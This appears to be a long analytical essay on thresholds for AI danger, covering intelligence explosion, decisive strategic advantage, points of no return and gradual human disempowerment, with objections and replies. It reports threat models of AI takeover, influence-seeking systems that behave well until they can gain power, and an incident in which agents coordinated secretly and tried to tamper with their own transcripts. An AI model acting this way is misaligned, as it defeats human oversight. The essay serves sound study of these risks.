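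It is harder to say what would happen once AI did all the research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates a related measure, the returns to research effort, for which 1 is again the dividing line. Its central estimates for three areas of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if returns stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about eighteen months. But Ho and Whitfill stress that their estimates are very uncertain and that the range includes values above and below 1.

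Several things could prevent an intelligence explosion, including a shortage of computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the effect of this shortage depends on whether more research labour can make up for it. If it can't, an explosion requires such strong returns that human researchers working alone could have caused one. Another possible obstacle is work that only people can do. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the outcome depends on whichever is slower, the growth of effective computing power or the decline in the share of tasks that need people. People therefore affect this threshold as a scarce kind of labour, and they would hold back an explosion just as much if they understood nothing about the systems they were helping to build.

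Acceleration can also stop. If training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one a thousand times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to just over $50 million. Further gains on the cheaper process then save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they think such spurts are likely because AI will help more with some parts of the work than with others.

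### Decisive strategic advantage

An AI system that improves quickly is dangerous to everyone else only if it can use its abilities. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, technological or otherwise, big enough for "complete world domination". An AI system or the project that controls it may hold this lead. According to Brundage, Bostrom argued that a single project might get far enough ahead to achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were.

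Bostrom's argument relies on feedback. He treated the growth of a system's intelligence as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. At what he called the crossover point, the system starts to supply most of that effort itself and may then pull ahead of its rivals. The economist Robin Hanson replied that intelligence consists of many separate mental skills that can't all be improved in one place, so he couldn't see how one project would outpace the rest of the world.

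The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler has to survive later attacks. An AI system could therefore cause a catastrophe without having a decisive advantage. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds that the attacker must prevent retaliation and be willing to go through with the attack. A weapon that gives a terrorist group a decisive advantage may therefore be useless to a democracy that is unwilling to use it. In the late 1940s, for example, only the United States had atomic bombs, and some senior officers wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union. The US never started one, and Eisenhower later balked at the number of people such a war would kill.

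Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, argued that such an advantage could arise without the sudden leap that many people thought it required. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he imagined Germany's 1939 army arriving in 1910 and judged that it would have had roughly a 90 percent chance of beating the whole world. A thirty-year lead was therefore probably enough for conquest in the industrial era. If AI made progress ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that length, and he thought one might keep its lead by hiding its discoveries.

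Kokotajlo later explained a mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A lead measured in ideas is different from a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has hoarded three years' worth of ideas, and then everyone starts innovating ten times as fast. Its rivals now need less than four months to find the same ideas. If most discoveries are public, the lead the company has and the lead it needs shrink together, so acceleration alone brings it no closer to domination. He still thought a company might succeed if it did about 30 percent of the important research itself.

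The correction is convincing, and it makes a decisive advantage less likely when many projects advance side by side. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly concludes that very advanced AI might defeat rivals who have today's systems but fail against rivals only slightly behind. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also doubts that such an advantage will be possible, but warns that governments might fear it enough to risk nuclear war to stop a rival from getting it.

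### Kokotajlo's point of no return

By then, Kokotajlo's interest had shifted from who could conquer the world to when people would lose the chance to prevent it. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk from AI can no longer do much about it. This may come years before any AI system holds political power, just as a chess player's position can be hopeless twenty moves before checkmate while the game still looks normal.

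He gives three examples. In the first, a company has a superhuman AI system safely contained, but nobody knows how to make such a system share human aims. Other companies will soon build and release their own, and there is no time left to persuade them not to. In the second, weak AI systems are spread through the economy and make so much money that politicians cannot slow them down, while safety research falls further behind. In the third, AI is good at very little except persuasion, but propaganda has made people so tribal that governments won't take the risk seriously.

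If Kokotajlo is right, people waiting for a dramatic event, such as robots in the streets or a power grid failure, would see it only after the outcome was settled. It would also be a mistake to treat the absence of such events as evidence that nothing important is happening, because life could feel as manageable as Altman expects on the day the last good chance to change course disappears.

The idea has some difficulties. Kokotajlo's definition refers to people working to reduce AI risk, who could lose their chance while a president or a general still had one. He also describes the date inconsistently, in one place as when people are too late to change direction and in another as when they have "significantly less influence" than before. These could be different dates, because people can lose a great deal of influence and still have enough to change direction. Kokotajlo accepts that influence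 might fade over several years, and that the process might already have begun, in which case there may be no single date.

It would also be hard to know whether the date had passed. In his examples about money and propaganda, the obstacle is that other people won't act, and political opposition sometimes collapses without warning. Anyone who gave up because they wrongly believed it was too late would help make it too late.

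### Why "human level" is the wrong threshold

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) criticise AI researchers for making human-level AI a guiding goal. It is an even worse guide to danger, though public debate often treats its arrival as the moment when everything changes. Several abilities matter separately, and none of them requires a system to match people at everything. For example, Go programs that could beat the best professionals were still below human level in one respect, because they had a blind spot that a good amateur could exploit.

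One of these abilities is speeding up AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reports that some analysts regard full automation of this research as the critical threshold. But partial automation already has effects. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, even though AI still failed at debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. The remaining human work limits the gain. If AI did 90 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only ten times faster.

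Human-level ability might not be enough for acceleration, either. An AI researcher exactly as good, fast and expensive as a person would add only as much as one more employee. Acceleration depends on AI researchers being cheap and numerous. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers.

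A takeover calls for different skills. Hacking, persuasion or military planning might be enough, and an AI system could have those skills while being poor at most jobs. Chan and colleagues describe the Hugging Face incident, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The agents were nowhere near able to seize power, but they had some of the relevant abilities while AI was still unreliable at ordinary office work. In Kokotajlo's propaganda example, the point of no return comes when AI can do hardly anything besides propaganda.

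Transforming the economy requires broader skills, and probably more time. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could improve faster and faster at optimising algorithms while neither its more general abilities nor the economy accelerated. Products also depend on factories, supply chains, physical experiments and official approval. To replace people altogether, AI systems would also need to run the power stations and make their own chips. This last threshold matters to anyone who expects an AI system to protect itself, because a system that killed or disabled its human suppliers too early would soon stop working.

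These abilities need not arrive in a fixed order. AI might speed up research first, become dangerous next and change most people's jobs last, or it might transform office work over ten years without ever becoming able to seize power. The gaps between these changes could also be short. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes Tom Davidson's forecast that AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. A government told that AI had reached human level would learn little about which of these thresholds AI had passed.

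### Blurred boundaries

A threshold can be real without having an exact location. Someone who grants all this could still object that AI speeds up research and takes over jobs by degrees, so perhaps there is only gradual change and no threshold at all. But two states can be quite distinct even when the boundary between them is blurred, as day and night are, though no particular minute separates them.

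*Davidson on takeoff speeds* makes a similar point using Mount Everest. The mountain's face is continuous, in that any spot on it is only slightly higher or lower than the spot a millimetre away, but nobody should ski down it.

Decisive advantage is blurred in this way. Kokotajlo compared armies using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A lead of 200 points gives about a 76 percent chance of winning, 400 points about 91 percent and 800 points about 99 percent. Each extra point adds only a tiny amount to the chance of winning, so no particular lead marks where an advantage becomes decisive. But a country whose enemy is 800 points ahead is in a very different position from one facing an equal.

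The feedback threshold, by contrast, is exactly at *E* = 1. People are unsure where AI stands relative to it, and they can easily mistake that uncertainty for vagueness in the threshold itself.

But the example of day and night shows only that gradual change is compatible with a real threshold, not that one exists. Height also varies gradually, and nothing special happens at the vague boundary between short people and tall ones. To show that a gradual change includes a threshold, someone has to identify what is different once it is crossed. With feedback, progress begins to accelerate unaided, and with a decisive advantage, the other side can no longer win. "Human level" doesn't meet this standard unless its supporters can name something that depends on it.

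### How defence moves the takeover threshold

The ability to take over the world depends partly on the state of the world. According to the EA Forum entry, a technology sufficient for domination in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. The same AI system could be an overwhelming threat to a society with weak computer security but manageable for one that had spent ten years preparing.

The Spanish conquests in the Americas show how much the defenders' situation matters. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader offered Cortés and Pizarro as examples of decisive advantage, since each defeated an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that the Spanish had help from many local rebels and from diseases to which the local people had no immunity. Kokotajlo answered that an AI system would find human allies too. He is probably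 right, but his point supports the view that the threshold is relative. The same few hundred men, with the same steel and horses, might well have lost to a healthy and united empire.

In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought a sophisticated AI system might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world of 2014, because the world was completely unprepared. He would have been surprised if this were still true by the time human-level AI looked plausible. Whether he was right depends on how quickly defences improve compared with threats. Chan and colleagues think the two might keep pace in computer security, where both can move at the speed of software. They are more worried about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

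In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Such a delay makes most sense if the takeover threshold can move, since waiting would achieve little if AI became unstoppable at a level of ability that people could not raise.

Yudkowsky and Soares also end up with a relative threshold. They say that their main conclusion doesn't depend on a fast take-off, and requires only that AI systems get better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. Like the moving-threshold view, theirs compares AI with humanity, but it compares their power to shape events rather than how much they understand. Greater power doesn't always come with greater understanding. An airline pilot controls where the plane goes, for example, but may understand its engines less well than the engineer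 who designed them.

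## The view that incremental loss of control is a risk of its own

Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose control once AI is better than they are at shaping events. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose it without any contest, because the institutions that now serve people would stop needing them. They published the full argument in January 2025. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the version for that July's International Conference on Machine Learning, states its conclusion in its full title: humanity faces an existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of a decline from which it never recovers, from gradual disempowerment. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) has since brought the idea to a general audience, under a headline that includes the words "may be the hardest to stop".

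The argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. They do this partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and buying, and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought instead, people will have less influence of both kinds.
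4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so trouble in one will spread to the others.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people will end up disempowered, perhaps for good, and in the worst case they will die out.

### Why institutions serve people now

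Societal alignment is the degree to which institutions such as markets and governments produce what people want. The argument assumes only that it is fairly high today. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that has summarised the argument, concedes that societies also produce wars and pollution, but points out that people have become far more numerous, richer and longer-lived.

People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a shop in order to change something. They can also influence institutions implicitly, without intending to, because institutions need them. A government that cares only about its army still has to run schools, because the army needs engineers, and keep farms going to feed those engineers, even if nobody can vote. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence is easy to underrate, since no one has ever seen a large economy or state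 that could do without people.

Being needed doesn't always protect people. The cotton plantations of the American South depended completely on enslaved workers and treated them cruelly. Being needed helps people only if they can refuse, leave or rebel, and so harm the interests of whoever needs them. The argument is therefore strongest as a claim about bargaining power. A threat to stop work gives workers that power only while no machine can do the work as cheaply.

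### The economy

According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending in the United States makes up nearly 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the country produces in a year, and labour receives about 60 percent. The figures overlap because the first measures spending and the second measures income, and workers spend most of their pay. Companies therefore need people both as staff and as customers.

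When earlier machines took people's jobs, those people moved to work that required more thought. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this will happen again if AI can do the thinking too, since it could also take the new jobs. A company might want to keep its human staff from loyalty or caution, but cheaper and faster rivals would make that hard. People can start to lose out well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that they will first lose out to teams of humans and AI assistants, whose work may already reflect human values less well.

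Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in human skills before AI overtakes them. Suppose that training as a specialist takes six years, costs $150,000 and then raises a person's pay by $30,000 a year. A student who expects AI to take over the job ten years from now will get only four years of higher pay, worth $120,000. That is less than the training costs, so she chooses other work. If most students reason this way, employers will run short of specialists and have to buy AI systems, even mediocre ones. The forecast can therefore reduce human influence even if it is wrong and AI has not improved.

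People can lose influence while growing richer, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. Suppose people's spending makes up 70 units of a 100-unit economy, and the other 30 go on things such as data centres, machinery and public services. If people's spending grows by 2 percent a year and the rest by 10 percent, after 35 years people's spending is about 140 units and the rest is about 843. People are twice as rich, but their share of demand has fallen from 70 percent to 14 percent. A company choosing what to make would have much less reason to consider what they want.

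These numbers leave out ownership. If people owned the data centres, they could live on the profits and tell the managers what to do, but they could use that power only as long as it didn't ruin them. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that overrules its AI's advice and sees the share price collapse, because the AI had a far better strategy. The board keeps its legal authority, but shareholders won't accept the losses from using it. Most people also own few shares, so even if ownership fully protected shareholders, it would not protect humanity as a whole.

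### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to ideas, customs and art. Until now, ideas have needed human minds to invent, adopt and spread them. This limits how harmful a lasting idea can be to its followers, just as a parasite that kills its host too quickly has trouble spreading. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. Because no children were born into the sect, it depended on converts and the orphans it took in, and eventually too few of them joined.

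AI weakens this limit because ideas no longer need people to spread them. AI systems can write a story, decide who sees it, and read and answer it. An idea could then spread because it suited the AI systems or the companies running them, whether or not it benefited people. AI can also offer companionship, which gives it a place in people's private lives that earlier media did not have. And it can test thousands of versions of a message and keep the ones that hold attention best. 80,000 Hours describes media companies that start by making addictive entertainment this way and end up with tools that can change how people vote.

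*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and calls culture the entry point of the whole process, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It says that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and changed election results, but the only work it cites for this dates from 2014, which is weak support for such a large claim. It is also doubtful that culture comes first, since companies could replace their workers to save money even if society's values had not changed. Culture may matter more later, when it affects whether anyone objects.

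Culture is the weakest of the paper's three cases. The biological limit on harmful customs is real but loose, since wars of religion, duelling and cigarettes all lasted for centuries while killing many of the people who kept them going. Losing this limit would therefore matter less than losing a tight one. The stronger worry is speed, because people usually need years of experience to find out that a new custom is bad for them, and by then AI could have replaced it with several others.

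### The state

A government needs people to pay taxes, fight and carry out its orders, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them productive and reasonably loyal. In August 1991, when hard-line Soviet leaders tried to seize power, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup failed within three days. With robots under their command, the plotters would not have needed people willing to carry out that order.

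Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits with states that live on oil revenue. A government that depends on income tax loses money when its people are sick, uneducated or on strike, so it has a reason to look after them and bargain with them. A government with oil wells can pay for its police and palaces with the work of a few thousand technicians, many of them foreign. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar incentives in an AI-funded state, and they write on their website that such states would have "little incentive to ensure citizens' representation".

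The comparison is useful because it is the closest thing to a real test of what happens when a state needs its people less. Norway shows its limits, since it was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one. So a state that stops needing its citizens' taxes can keep serving them, at least if strong institutions are already in place. But Norway is less reassuring than it looks, because it still needs Norwegian soldiers, judges, nurses and tax inspectors. Oil replaces only one of the things a state gets from its people, while AI could replace them all.

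People could gradually lose control while keeping the vote. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which elections still take place but representatives approve whatever the algorithms recommend. Governments respect the vote partly because ignoring it risks strikes, unpaid taxes and a mutinous army. If AI removes those risks, the vote's force depends on officials' willingness to obey the law, which has often been enough in settled democracies but has failed elsewhere.

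### How one loss leads to another

People could respond by using one institution to repair another. If AI takes their wages, they could vote for a government that taxes the AI companies and pays everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this would help with poverty but would make citizens newly dependent on the state. The state would no longer need a share of workers' wages, so citizens could not strike or withhold taxes if a later government cut the payments or attached conditions to them.

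Companies would also use their growing wealth to influence the government that was supposed to tax them and to persuade the public that replacing workers was good. Kulveit and colleagues give this as the main reason people might fail to coordinate against what was happening even if they saw it.

How bad this gets depends on the strength of the links. Suppose that each point of influence people lose in one system makes them lose *g* further points in the others. The total loss is then

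1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1/(1 − *g*), provided that *g* is less than 1.

An initial loss of one point grows to a total of two if *g* is 0.5 and ten if *g* is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that *g* is above zero, since rich companies lobby and governments shape culture. But they don't estimate *g*, and their conclusion that the loss would be effectively irreversible requires either a high value or some other obstacle to recovery.

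The same links can also work in people's favour. Voters who won back some influence over the state could use it to protect their jobs, and people with secure jobs are freer to demand more as voters. The links between the three systems therefore make the outcome more extreme, but they don't determine its direction. The argument's pessimism comes from the claim that AI pushes all three in the same direction at once.

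### Where understanding matters

If every adult understood AI systems, markets and laws perfectly but nothing else changed, only some of the mechanisms in the paper would stop working.

| Mechanism | Would it still work if people understood everything? |
|---|---|
| Companies replace workers with cheaper AI | Yes |
| Students avoid skills that AI will soon have | Yes |
| The state lives on AI profits and stops needing income tax | Yes |
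| AI replaces soldiers and officials who might refuse orders | Yes |
| Citizens come to depend on payments from the state | Yes |
| Markets move too fast for people to follow | Partly |
| Laws become too complex for people to read | No |
| AI shapes people's opinions without their noticing | Mostly not |

Markets are a mixed case because speed and difficulty are separate problems. A trader who studies a two-second crash afterwards may understand every step of it, but she still couldn't have intervened in time. Better understanding would help her write rules in advance, such as an automatic halt to trading, but it would not let her supervise the trades as they happened.

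Complex laws are the clearest case in which people keep formal power but don't understand enough to use it. If AI systems draft statutes that run to a million pages and only other AI systems can interpret them, a citizen can't tell which clause has harmed her, and her representative can't tell which one to repeal. 80,000 Hours gives a similar example of officials who want to change a public service but no longer understand the AI systems running it well enough to succeed.

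In the "yes" rows, the problem is that people have nothing left to bargain with. For example, two firms might each earn $10 million a year while both keep human managers. If only one switches to AI, it earns $14 million and its rival earns $4 million. If both switch, they compete harder and earn $8 million each. Each firm earns more by switching whatever the other does, so both switch and end up poorer. The owners can know all these figures and still be stuck unless they have an agreement that someone can enforce.

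The paper therefore gives only limited support to the view that human understanding sets the threshold. Its central mechanism is that people lose influence when institutions stop needing them, which could happen even if people understood everything. A lack of understanding is also not enough by itself to disempower them. Few savers understand how their pension fund trades, but the fund needs their money, and courts will punish its managers for stealing it. Not understanding mostly matters later, when it makes a loss of influence harder to notice or reverse. A supporter of the moving threshold could fairly make the narrower claim that understanding helps determine when the loss of control becomes irreversible, rather than when it begins.

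### Bad proxies, weakened societies and dependence

Understanding plays a much bigger part in an older account of slow failure, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March 2019). It describes a world run by AI systems that pursue goals because those goals are easy to measure. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but working out whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants takes a real understanding of what one is doing and why.

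Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expected measurable goals to win out over goals that are hard to measure. Police forces would reduce the number of reported crimes, at first by preventing crime and eventually by hiding information and suppressing complaints. Companies would treat profit as the measure of the value they deliver, and in time would earn it mostly through manipulation and theft. Advisers to investors who wanted to do good with their money would merely convince them that they were doing good.

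People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures. But Christiano thought that as the system grew more complex, this work would become too hard for human reasoning, and people would hand it to AI systems pursuing measurable goals of their own. In the comments, he added that by then a person would need to engage with facts "beyond human comprehension" to see the deep problem. The loss of understanding is part of the cause here, because the process would stop if people could always tell a real fall in crime from a faked one.

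The second half of his post describes something closer to a takeover. Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well as long as that is the best way to gain more. Then a war or a cyberattack could set off a chain of failures from which people could not recover. People might also lose control without any visible disaster, and discover it when, for example, nobody carries out a general's order.

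Both halves assume that researchers have failed to solve what Christiano calls intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. He thought they would probably solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe can unfold even if each AI system does what its operator asks.

Christiano also thought the slow phase could be short, perhaps about a year. He said that if people had built a shell of solar collectors around the sun by 2050, few would care what had happened in 2048. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied in the same thread that such a half-controlled world would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to fix the remaining problems, while people who had lost the power to fix them would soon lose nearly everything. If Shulman is right, people would lose control step by step,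 but the process could still be quick.

Other accounts place the danger in the harm that AI does gradually. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, many smaller AI-related harms weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. She compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which each do very little but can together cause irreversible damage.

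Her main scenario is set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Mass surveillance has destroyed people's trust in their governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too busy with crises and broken infrastructure at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

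None of the earlier harms would have been enough alone, and a healthier society might have recovered from the same blackout after a terrible month. Kasirzadeh's mechanism is therefore a loss of resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover. In her scenario institutions break down, whereas in the worst case that "Gradual Disempowerment" describes, the economy may run extremely well but no longer serve people. A government that watched only for growing fragility might miss that second scenario.

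Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived and recovered. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it gives little reason to expect permanent damage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both her account and Kulveit and colleagues', raises the question of which mechanisms such gradual scenarios leave out.

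*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the slow route "erosion of control" and lists it beside the deliberate release of a dangerous AI agent and runaway AI research. In this scenario, companies that won't let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that do. Once AI sets the pace of business, people need more AI to keep up. They entrust it with emails first, then with whole departments and supply chains, and lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Eventually they can't switch it off any more than they could switch off the power grid, and no government dares to remove it from the army while its rivals keep theirs.

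Hendrycks and his co-authors write that commerce will outpace human comprehension, but they treat this as a result of competition. In their account, companies adopt AI because it is faster, and its speed then makes the business hard to follow.

Christiano explained on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, why people would eventually be unable to reverse such a process. He imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the system as a whole could stop anyone who tried to dismantle it.

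"Erosion of control" and "Gradual Disempowerment" describe dependence in opposite directions. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that people will need AI, while Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will stop needing people. The two often occur together, but they can occur separately. A patient on a ventilator depends completely on the machine, but hospital staff still run it for the patient's benefit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. Dependence is dangerous when people need the system, the system doesn't need them, and nobody else has both the power and the wish to protect them.

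| Account | What causes the loss | Must AI have aims its users did not intend? | Part played by limited understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | No | Makes the loss harder to notice and reverse |
| Christiano, slow failure | AI pursues goals that are easy to measure | Yes | Essential, since people can't correct the measures |
| Christiano, sudden failure | AI systems seek influence | Yes | Lets those systems avoid detection |
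| Kasirzadeh | Many harms weaken society until a shock destroys it | No | Minor, mostly through misinformation |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | People and armies can't do without AI | No | Follows from the speed of competition |

### Why its holders call it a separate risk

People who regard gradual disempowerment as a separate risk start from the premise that it can happen without any AI system scheming. If an AI deceived its makers, they would want to stop it once they knew. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems can be open about everything they do. In 80,000 Hours' description of the early stages, a financial firm uses AI to beat its competitors and a politician uses it to win an election. Both have gained power, so neither feels disempowered, and their rivals copy them.

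Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that incremental loss of control and AI takeover may respond in opposite ways to the same change. He thinks AI agents are still too unreliable to take over. Waymo made its driverless cars reliable by first confining them to Phoenix suburbs with new roads and predictable sunshine. Skorburg expects companies to make other AI reliable in a similar way, by rebuilding human work around what AI can handle, and this worries him more than a rebellion does. His argument is plausible for offices and warehouses. But unreliability protects less against takeover than he suggests, because an agent that fails nine times out of ten can still do great harm if it can make thousands of attempts.

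A slow loss of influence may also cause no alarm. A failed takeover would be shocking, and people might respond to it as they have to nuclear accidents. In a slow decline there is no such event, since output rises, elections take place, and each step looks like an ordinary business decision. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* adds that visible crises use up governments' attention. When an industry collapses, they rush to provide emergency relief, while nobody deals with the slower decline in what people contribute to the economy. Christiano likewise thought that most people might never agree that things had gone wrong, since many would be getting richer and experts would honestly disagree.

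The amount of influence people have today is a poor guide to their risk of losing it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores current human influence from 0 (none) to 1 (strong) and treats the probability of permanent loss separately. A country under foreign occupation might score 0.2 and have every prospect of recovering. A prosperous democracy that scores 0.8 could be in more danger if it is dismantling everything that would let its people recover from a later loss.

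The most important claim for policy is that making each AI system loyal to its user would not prevent a gradual loss of control. If every boat in a fishing fleet does exactly what its captain wants, and every captain wants to catch as many fish as possible, the fleet will destroy the cod. Making the boats more obedient would not prevent this and might speed it up. In the same way, a loyal AI will help a company cut its wage bill, a lobbyist weaken the law that would have protected the workers, and a minister run his department without civil servants who might object. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that researchers also need to study how a whole society of people and AI systems can stay aligned with what people want.

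This is a good argument for treating the two risks as separate, because either could occur even if the other were prevented. If researchers made every AI system perfectly obedient, a takeover by AI would be impossible, but employers and governments would still have reasons to replace people. If governments protected human jobs and human officials by law, a single deceptive system might still seize power. Of the three effects that Bales attributes to a takeover, only domination requires AI systems to exercise power over people, and the other two could also result from slow replacement.

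Separate risks can still make each other worse. An AI system that wanted to seize power would find it much easier in a country where AI already ran the banks, the ministries and most of the army. Christiano expected influence-seeking systems to turn a slow decline into a sudden one in this way. Someone worried only about takeover therefore has a reason to care about gradual replacement too.

Not every loss of influence would be a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours points out that people might flourish if benevolent AI systems ran society for them, or might one day decide to hand the future to successors they considered worthy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also notes that judging the loss means deciding which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Someone who mainly wants safety and comfort may not mind having little say over society's direction. Kulveit and colleagues answer that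 this comfort would depend on institutions with no lasting reason to provide it, and that people without influence could do nothing if it stopped.

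## The view that incremental loss is not a separate risk, or would be stopped

Kulveit and colleagues have critics who take the dangers of AI as seriously as they do. Some think people would lose influence gradually only if AI systems failed to serve their users, which would make misaligned AI the real problem. Slow and sudden loss of control might also be the same risk at different speeds. Even if gradual loss is a separate risk, people might see it coming and resist.

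### Would loyal AI systems warn people?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied to Kulveit and colleagues on the forum LessWrong. He doubted that people would lose power in this way if developers could align each AI system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician and alignment researcher, had raised much the same objection there in 2021, in reply to a story by Andrew Critch in which companies run by AI gradually displace people. She thought the AI systems in his story were misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they did not pursue the goals of their own users and owners.

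Suppose Maria, an accountant, has an AI adviser that forecasts far better than she can and shares her goals. She does not want to end up powerless, so if a new law or a change at work would leave her that way, the adviser will tell her and suggest what to do about it. If everyone has an adviser this good and they all become powerless anyway, it seems that the advisers were either incompetent or did not share their users' goals. On this argument, gradual disempowerment would be a result of misaligned AI, and solving alignment would also prevent it.

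The objection that incremental loss is not a separate risk is interesting only if "aligned" keeps its usual meaning, that a system tries to do what its own user or designer wants. If AI counted as misaligned whenever people lost power, the objection would be true by definition, but aligning AI would then include fixing the tax system and merger law, which no developer can do by training a model better.

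An adviser that is aligned in this sense can still recommend a step that harms everyone once everyone takes it. Suppose a country has a million workers, and each can earn an extra $1,000 a year by letting AI do most of her job. Each time someone does so, employers and the government depend a little less on people in general, which costs every worker in the country, say, a fifth of a cent a year. Each worker's own decision earns her $1,000 and costs her a fifth of a cent, so a loyal adviser will recommend it. But if all the workers do the same, each bears a cost of $2,000 and ends up $1,000 worse off.

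Her adviser would also tell her that a rule stopping everyone from doing this would be worth $1,000 a year to her, and that she should vote for a party that proposed one. The other workers would get the same advice. Greenblatt is therefore right that people with capable and loyal advisers would not gradually lose power without being told. This matters because one reason to fear a slow loss is that nobody may notice it. But a million people who had received the same warning would still need some way to get a rule adopted and enforced.

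### Could the advisers make a deal?

AI advisers might be very good at coordinating large groups. A million people can't all negotiate with one another, but their advisers could do it in an afternoon and then check that everyone was keeping the agreement. They might start with a pledge that binds its signers only after 600,000 people have joined, so that nobody risks giving up the money alone.

If exactly 600,000 sign, the other 400,000 workers still hand their jobs to AI. Each signer loses $800, which is better than losing $1,000, while each holdout gains $200. Everyone would prefer to be a holdout, and a loyal adviser will try to make its user one. A pledge that needed all million signatures would remove the temptation to hold out, but one person could block it.

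A law works better because it binds the holdouts too. Maria gives up nothing by voting for it, and voting against it wouldn't exempt her if it passed. So loyal advisers could solve the problem in a country whose government enforces its laws and still does what most voters want. Many countries meet both conditions today. But Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to become less responsive as they come to need people less, so voters would have to act on the advice early.

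There is no world government to pass such a law for every country. A country that limits AI may worry about falling behind its rivals, and its leaders' advisers would again have to negotiate pledges. An agreement among fewer than 200 governments would be easier to reach and check than one among a million workers, but a single large country that stayed out could ruin it.

The example also assumes that everyone loses equally. The owners of AI companies might do very well when people hand over their jobs, and their advisers, which are just as loyal as Maria's, would help them block the law. If money buys better advice, the people with the most to gain from blocking the law will also have the best help. Greenblatt had a similar worry, that a few people might use AI to take power over everyone else. He regarded this as a different problem with different remedies, but it is still a case in which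 AI can serve its users faithfully while most people lose power.

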